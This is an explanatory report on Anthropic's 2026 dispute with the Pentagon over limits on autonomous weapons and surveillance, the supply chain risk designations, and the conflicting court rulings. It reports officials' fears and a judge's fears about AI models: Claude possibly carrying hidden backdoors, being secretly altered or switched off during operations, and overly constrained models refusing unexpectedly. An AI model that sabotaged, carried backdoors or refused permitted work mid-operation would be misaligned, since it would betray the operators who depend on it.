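Anthropic defended the weapons limit mainly as a judgment about its product. Amodei wrote in his statement of 26 February that today's models are too unreliable and that fully autonomous weapons without proper oversight may lack the judgment of trained troops. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In a January email, he had told Michael that the proposed limits came from how "these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. If that is the reason, better models could remove the need for the limit.

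Amodei's main argument for the surveillance limit, by contrast, was about democratic values and gaps in the law, and a more reliable model would increase that worry. He also gave one technical reason in the negotiations, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In court, Anthropic added that giving up limits it considers essential would contradict its "deeply held values".

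Hegseth is therefore right that at least one of the limits rests on a moral and political belief, but it is much harder to call that belief left-wing. Amodei pointed out that warrantless purchases of Americans' data have drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists both the libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union among the company's outside supporters, although a group can object to how the government punished Anthropic without endorsing the company's contract terms.

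The Pentagon's best argument applies whether or not the limits are left-wing. Congress decides what the military may do, courts interpret the law, and voters can remove the president who gives the orders, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier can forbid something the law permits, a private company has taken over part of a public decision, and other suppliers may want to do the same. Hegseth makes this point with his Boeing comparison. Amodei told CBS News, as reported by PPC Land, that the company accepted some 98 or 99 per cent of the military's use cases and objected to only two. By the Pentagon's reasoning, the company should not have a veto over even those two.

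Several commentators sided with Hegseth. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued that even a harmless-sounding term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, gives control to whoever defines the words. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, considered Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable. He reasoned that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, no government will let a private company decide how its military may use it.

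Luckey's point is strong against the surveillance limit, because "mass" and "surveillance" both need interpreting and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier's interpretation. It is weaker against the limit on autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined fairly precisely.

Anthropic replies that the Pentagon was always free to use another supplier. In its brief, the company accepts that the department "may choose its contractors, negotiate its contract terms", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch. "Veto" also overstates Anthropic's power, since the company had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. It could complain of a breach afterwards or decline to renew the contract. Still, the prospect of losing a model puts real pressure on a department that has built it into its planning.

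The Boeing comparison fits the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit. Aircraft makers tell customers what their aircraft cannot safely do, and Anthropic's usage policy similarly covers uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". That phrase fairly describes the weapons limit. But Claude may be very good at surveillance, so that limit is closer to Boeing selling a sound aircraft and restricting where the air force may fly it.

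The veto argument relied heavily on two disputed stories. A defence official told The Washington Post in February that Michael had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. If the official was right, the Pentagon had good reason to worry, because a missile attack would leave no time to call a supplier. Without a record of the conversation, outsiders cannot tell who was right.

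The other story is the claim that Anthropic questioned Claude's part in the Maduro raid. Amodei denied it to Hegseth in person and wrote two days later that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". That would still be literally true if an employee had asked Palantir what Claude did in the raid. Anthropic cannot monitor the Pentagon's use of its model, so asking a partner is one of the few ways it could learn whether anyone had broken its terms. A military customer could still reasonably dislike the question.

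### A lawful purchase of data

Suppose a Pentagon office buys location and web-browsing records for ten million American phones from a commercial broker. An analyst then asks Claude to match the records, identify each phone's owner, and profile the owner's movements, friends and habits. Amodei says in his statement that the government can buy such records without a warrant. If no other rule forbids the analysis, the "any lawful use" clause would permit it.

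The analysis probably breaches Anthropic's limit because it covers millions of Americans whom nobody suspects of anything. Searching the same records only for the contacts of one known foreign spy might not breach it, because Anthropic could treat that work as lawful counterintelligence, which Amodei says he supports. The contract would have to specify who decides the hard cases in between.

Claude's political views make no difference at any step. If a model that praised Trump and Obama equally took its place, the analysis would still be lawful and likely to breach the limit. Claude Gov might well carry out the whole task without objecting, since the restriction is in the contract.

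### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's post of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. On their face, these terms are very close to the two limits Anthropic had just lost its place over.

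OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", and the contract language it published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so it could weaken that limit without OpenAI's consent. Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place even if Pentagon policy changed. This difference could matter a great deal to Hegseth, because OpenAI's version left the decision with the government.

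The gap on surveillance soon narrowed. After critics objected that the original terms were too weak, Altman said in early March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had added language against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. That seems to rule out the ten-million-phone analysis too. The Pentagon could evidently accept a written restriction on surveillance from a supplier, at least one that had first agreed to the principle of lawful use.

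OpenAI's example also weakens the claim that slanted answers caused the break with Anthropic. In the Post's test a few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-leaning answers almost twice as often as Claude did.

### Anthropic's politics

The complaint that Anthropic is partisan rests on the company's political activity in Washington and the states. Sacks accused it of using fear to shape regulation, and Wirtschafter notes that it opposed the administration's efforts to override state AI laws and gave money to political action committees fighting those efforts. This is political opposition to a Trump policy, but it is also ordinary lobbying on a question that divides Republicans, as the Senate's 99-1 vote against a ban on state AI laws showed.

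In an internal message that leaked in early March, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He apologised for the tone. The message could not have caused the break, because he wrote it afterwards, but it makes it hard to argue that he is indifferent to party politics.

Anthropic has responded publicly by pointing to its record on national security. In a February statement, Amodei said the company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, and that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also supports strict controls on chip exports. This record counters the suspicion that Anthropic is hostile to the military, but it is little evidence of whether the company favours Democrats,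 because politicians in both parties hold the same views on China.

The company's supporters in court are better evidence of whether the label fits, because some are not obvious allies of a "radical left" company. They include Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank.

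## How did the courts read Hegseth's words?

A federal judge in California treated Hegseth's words as evidence that he had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, attributing Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to the company's refusal to accept the contract terms. Both rulings stand because he had made the designation under two different laws.

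### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's formal papers of 3 March relied on two statutes, though his post of 27 February had mentioned none. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that the global trade in information technology had left military networks open to attack. It lets a defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of any executive agency can use it. It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary.

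Both laws require some procedure first. Under the 2010 law, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The 2018 law, codified as *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers, then notice to the supplier and a chance to respond. When an urgent national security interest is at stake, the agency can delay the notice and act before the supplier responds, but it must complete the required steps as soon as practicable afterwards.

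Ordinary federal trial courts hear challenges under the 2010 law. A supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, it also challenged Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company.

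### The test for retaliation

In both courts Anthropic argued that the government had retaliated against it for speech that the First Amendment protects. In the California court, a plaintiff must show three things:

1. it engaged in constitutionally protected activity;
2. the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing;
3. the protected activity was "a substantial motivating factor" in that response.

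The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

The case depended on the difference between refusing a contract term and explaining the refusal in public. Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company that rejects its terms, but the Pentagon may not punish the company for telling newspapers why it rejected them.

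### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Biden appointee, temporarily blocked all the measures on 26 March. Fortune (2026) reported that she called the government's position "really troubling" at a hearing on 30 July. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the essential facts.

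The government argued that the case involved no protected speech, only a contract negotiation. Lin replied that the Supreme Court has recognised that negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Amodei had published a long essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January, and had discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Lin thought he was debating how far any government should use advanced AI, a much broader question than the terms of one contract. The government did not contest the second part of the test.

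For the third part, motive, Lin relied on the two posts of 27 February. She wrote that Hegseth "expressly tied Anthropic's punishment to its attitude and rhetoric in the press", and quoted his phrases about arrogance, "sanctimonious rhetoric", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". She also quoted Trump's "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media before his department began the formal process, and she thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of the company.

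Her reading of "strong-arm" is debatable, because the specific grievances in both posts were about the contract. "Arrogance" is also a natural word for a supplier who won't give way. "Rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" support her reading better, because they describe how someone talks.

The Pentagon's risk memo is stronger evidence, since it gives official reasons. Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the four-page memo on 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's post. He complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also gave reasons unrelated to the press, saying that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and questioned a use of its technology during active operations. Lin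 wrote that the memo rested "principally" on Anthropic's publicity, which seems too strong. But speech only has to be a substantial motive, and it is hard to conclude from the memo that it wasn't.

Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon there to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. In the part of the memo closest to the complaint about "woke AI", Michael warns that Claude "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", but he gives no example of either.

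### Would the Pentagon have done it anyway?

The government answered that if Anthropic had refused the term and kept quiet, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk". Its lawyers pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that Hegseth acted only after it refused.

At a meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses". This suggests he was ready to act on a refusal alone.

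Lin gave two reasons for rejecting the argument. First, the government's lawyers had told her that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. The lawyers' statement is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February, because they wrote it months later to defend a decision he had already made.

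Her second reason is better. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company security clearances and praised it. In the government's records, nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute.

Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they kept trying to work with Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to obtain Claude through the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic offered its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work and briefed several agencies on it. On 17 April, Amodei had talks with White House officials that Anthropic called "productive and constructive," and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos.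 The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

The government argued that its willingness to keep negotiating showed that speech was not the problem. Lin saw two parallel efforts, a private one to reach a deal and a public one to punish Anthropic. Hegseth may instead have used the designation as leverage to get the contract term he wanted, which would explain the same facts about as well. In that case, he was neither afraid of sabotage nor mainly concerned with what Amodei had said. That would undermine the Pentagon's stated reasons without proving retaliation for speech.

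Lin's other findings do not depend on Hegseth's motive. She held that the 2010 law covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before deployment. Michael swore on 17 March that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but dropped the claim in his next declaration a week later. The government then relied on the risk that a future version might be compromised when delivered, which Lin said was a risk with many software vendors.

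Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He told Congress that no milder measure would work but did not discuss any milder ones. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, but Hegseth used Michael's instead. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Lin also ruled that Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond beforehand.

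She did not decide Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, which would have most directly tested the legal significance of words like "woke" and "ideology". Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer had filed the only outside brief for the government on the D.C. Circuit's docket, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United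 States Department of War*. Anthropic's supporters there included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had favoured the government from the start. On 8 April, three judges declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision.

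At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin later drew the opposite conclusion from Claude being a black box, asking why the government had singled out Anthropic when it had conceded to her that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

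Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He drew the department's reasons largely from a memorandum by an undersecretary. The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could together make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

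Katsas described a "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, Federal Times reported. This fear concerns refusals rather than the two limits. It has some basis, but it would apply to a model from any supplier, including one that had accepted the "any lawful use" clause. The contract dispute set Anthropic apart, and Katsas evidently thought the Pentagon could reasonably treat that dispute as a warning about the product.

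The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports the holding that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech. If so, Hegseth's insults matter much less. They show what he thought of the refusal, but a customer may act on a refusal even if he also insults the company. Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution.

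Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented, chiefly over what the 2018 law means. She wrote that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Her point resembles Lin's reading of the older law, that Congress was worried about suppliers who deceive the government, not those who argue with it openly. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare article, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

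Hegseth responded to the decision with a short post on X: "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk".

### Where the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the statutes. Lin read one statute to require an adversary, and the D.C. Circuit did not read the other that way, so the same conduct could meet only the second definition. The procedures also differ, because only the 2018 law expressly lets an agency delay notice in urgent cases.

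The courts also reviewed different measures. Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors reached far beyond military systems, and Lin cited their breadth as part of the evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, which is easier to explain as a buyer's caution.

But the same First Amendment applies in both courts, and their rulings on it do conflict. Lin found that the formal designation under the 2010 law was itself retaliatory. Hegseth signed the corresponding designation under the 2018 law on the same day, after the same quarrel, and the D.C. Circuit found it lawful. It is hard to believe that he meant one document to punish speech and the other to manage a risk. The courts also disagreed about due process, although the urgency exception may explain some of that disagreement.

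### What is in force now

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

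A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, Vincent reported. The group includes Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, who held senior posts under Democratic presidents, though it says its members served in administrations of both parties. The officials called the designation a pretext because Hegseth announced the penalty before his department had produced a justification. They also wrote that "No other court can revisit it", since Congress sends every challenge under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit.

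By 20 November, the full court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment.

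| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Federal agencies' use of Claude | Lin has blocked its enforcement |
| Hegseth's ban of 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin has blocked its enforcement |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic's sales for national security systems | Lin has vacated it |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon's use of Claude, and contractors' use of it on defence contracts | In force |

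Soon after Lin's ruling, Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) warned contractors in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that it left the second designation in place. A defence contractor may still use Claude for unrelated work, but lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again, because Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose another supplier.
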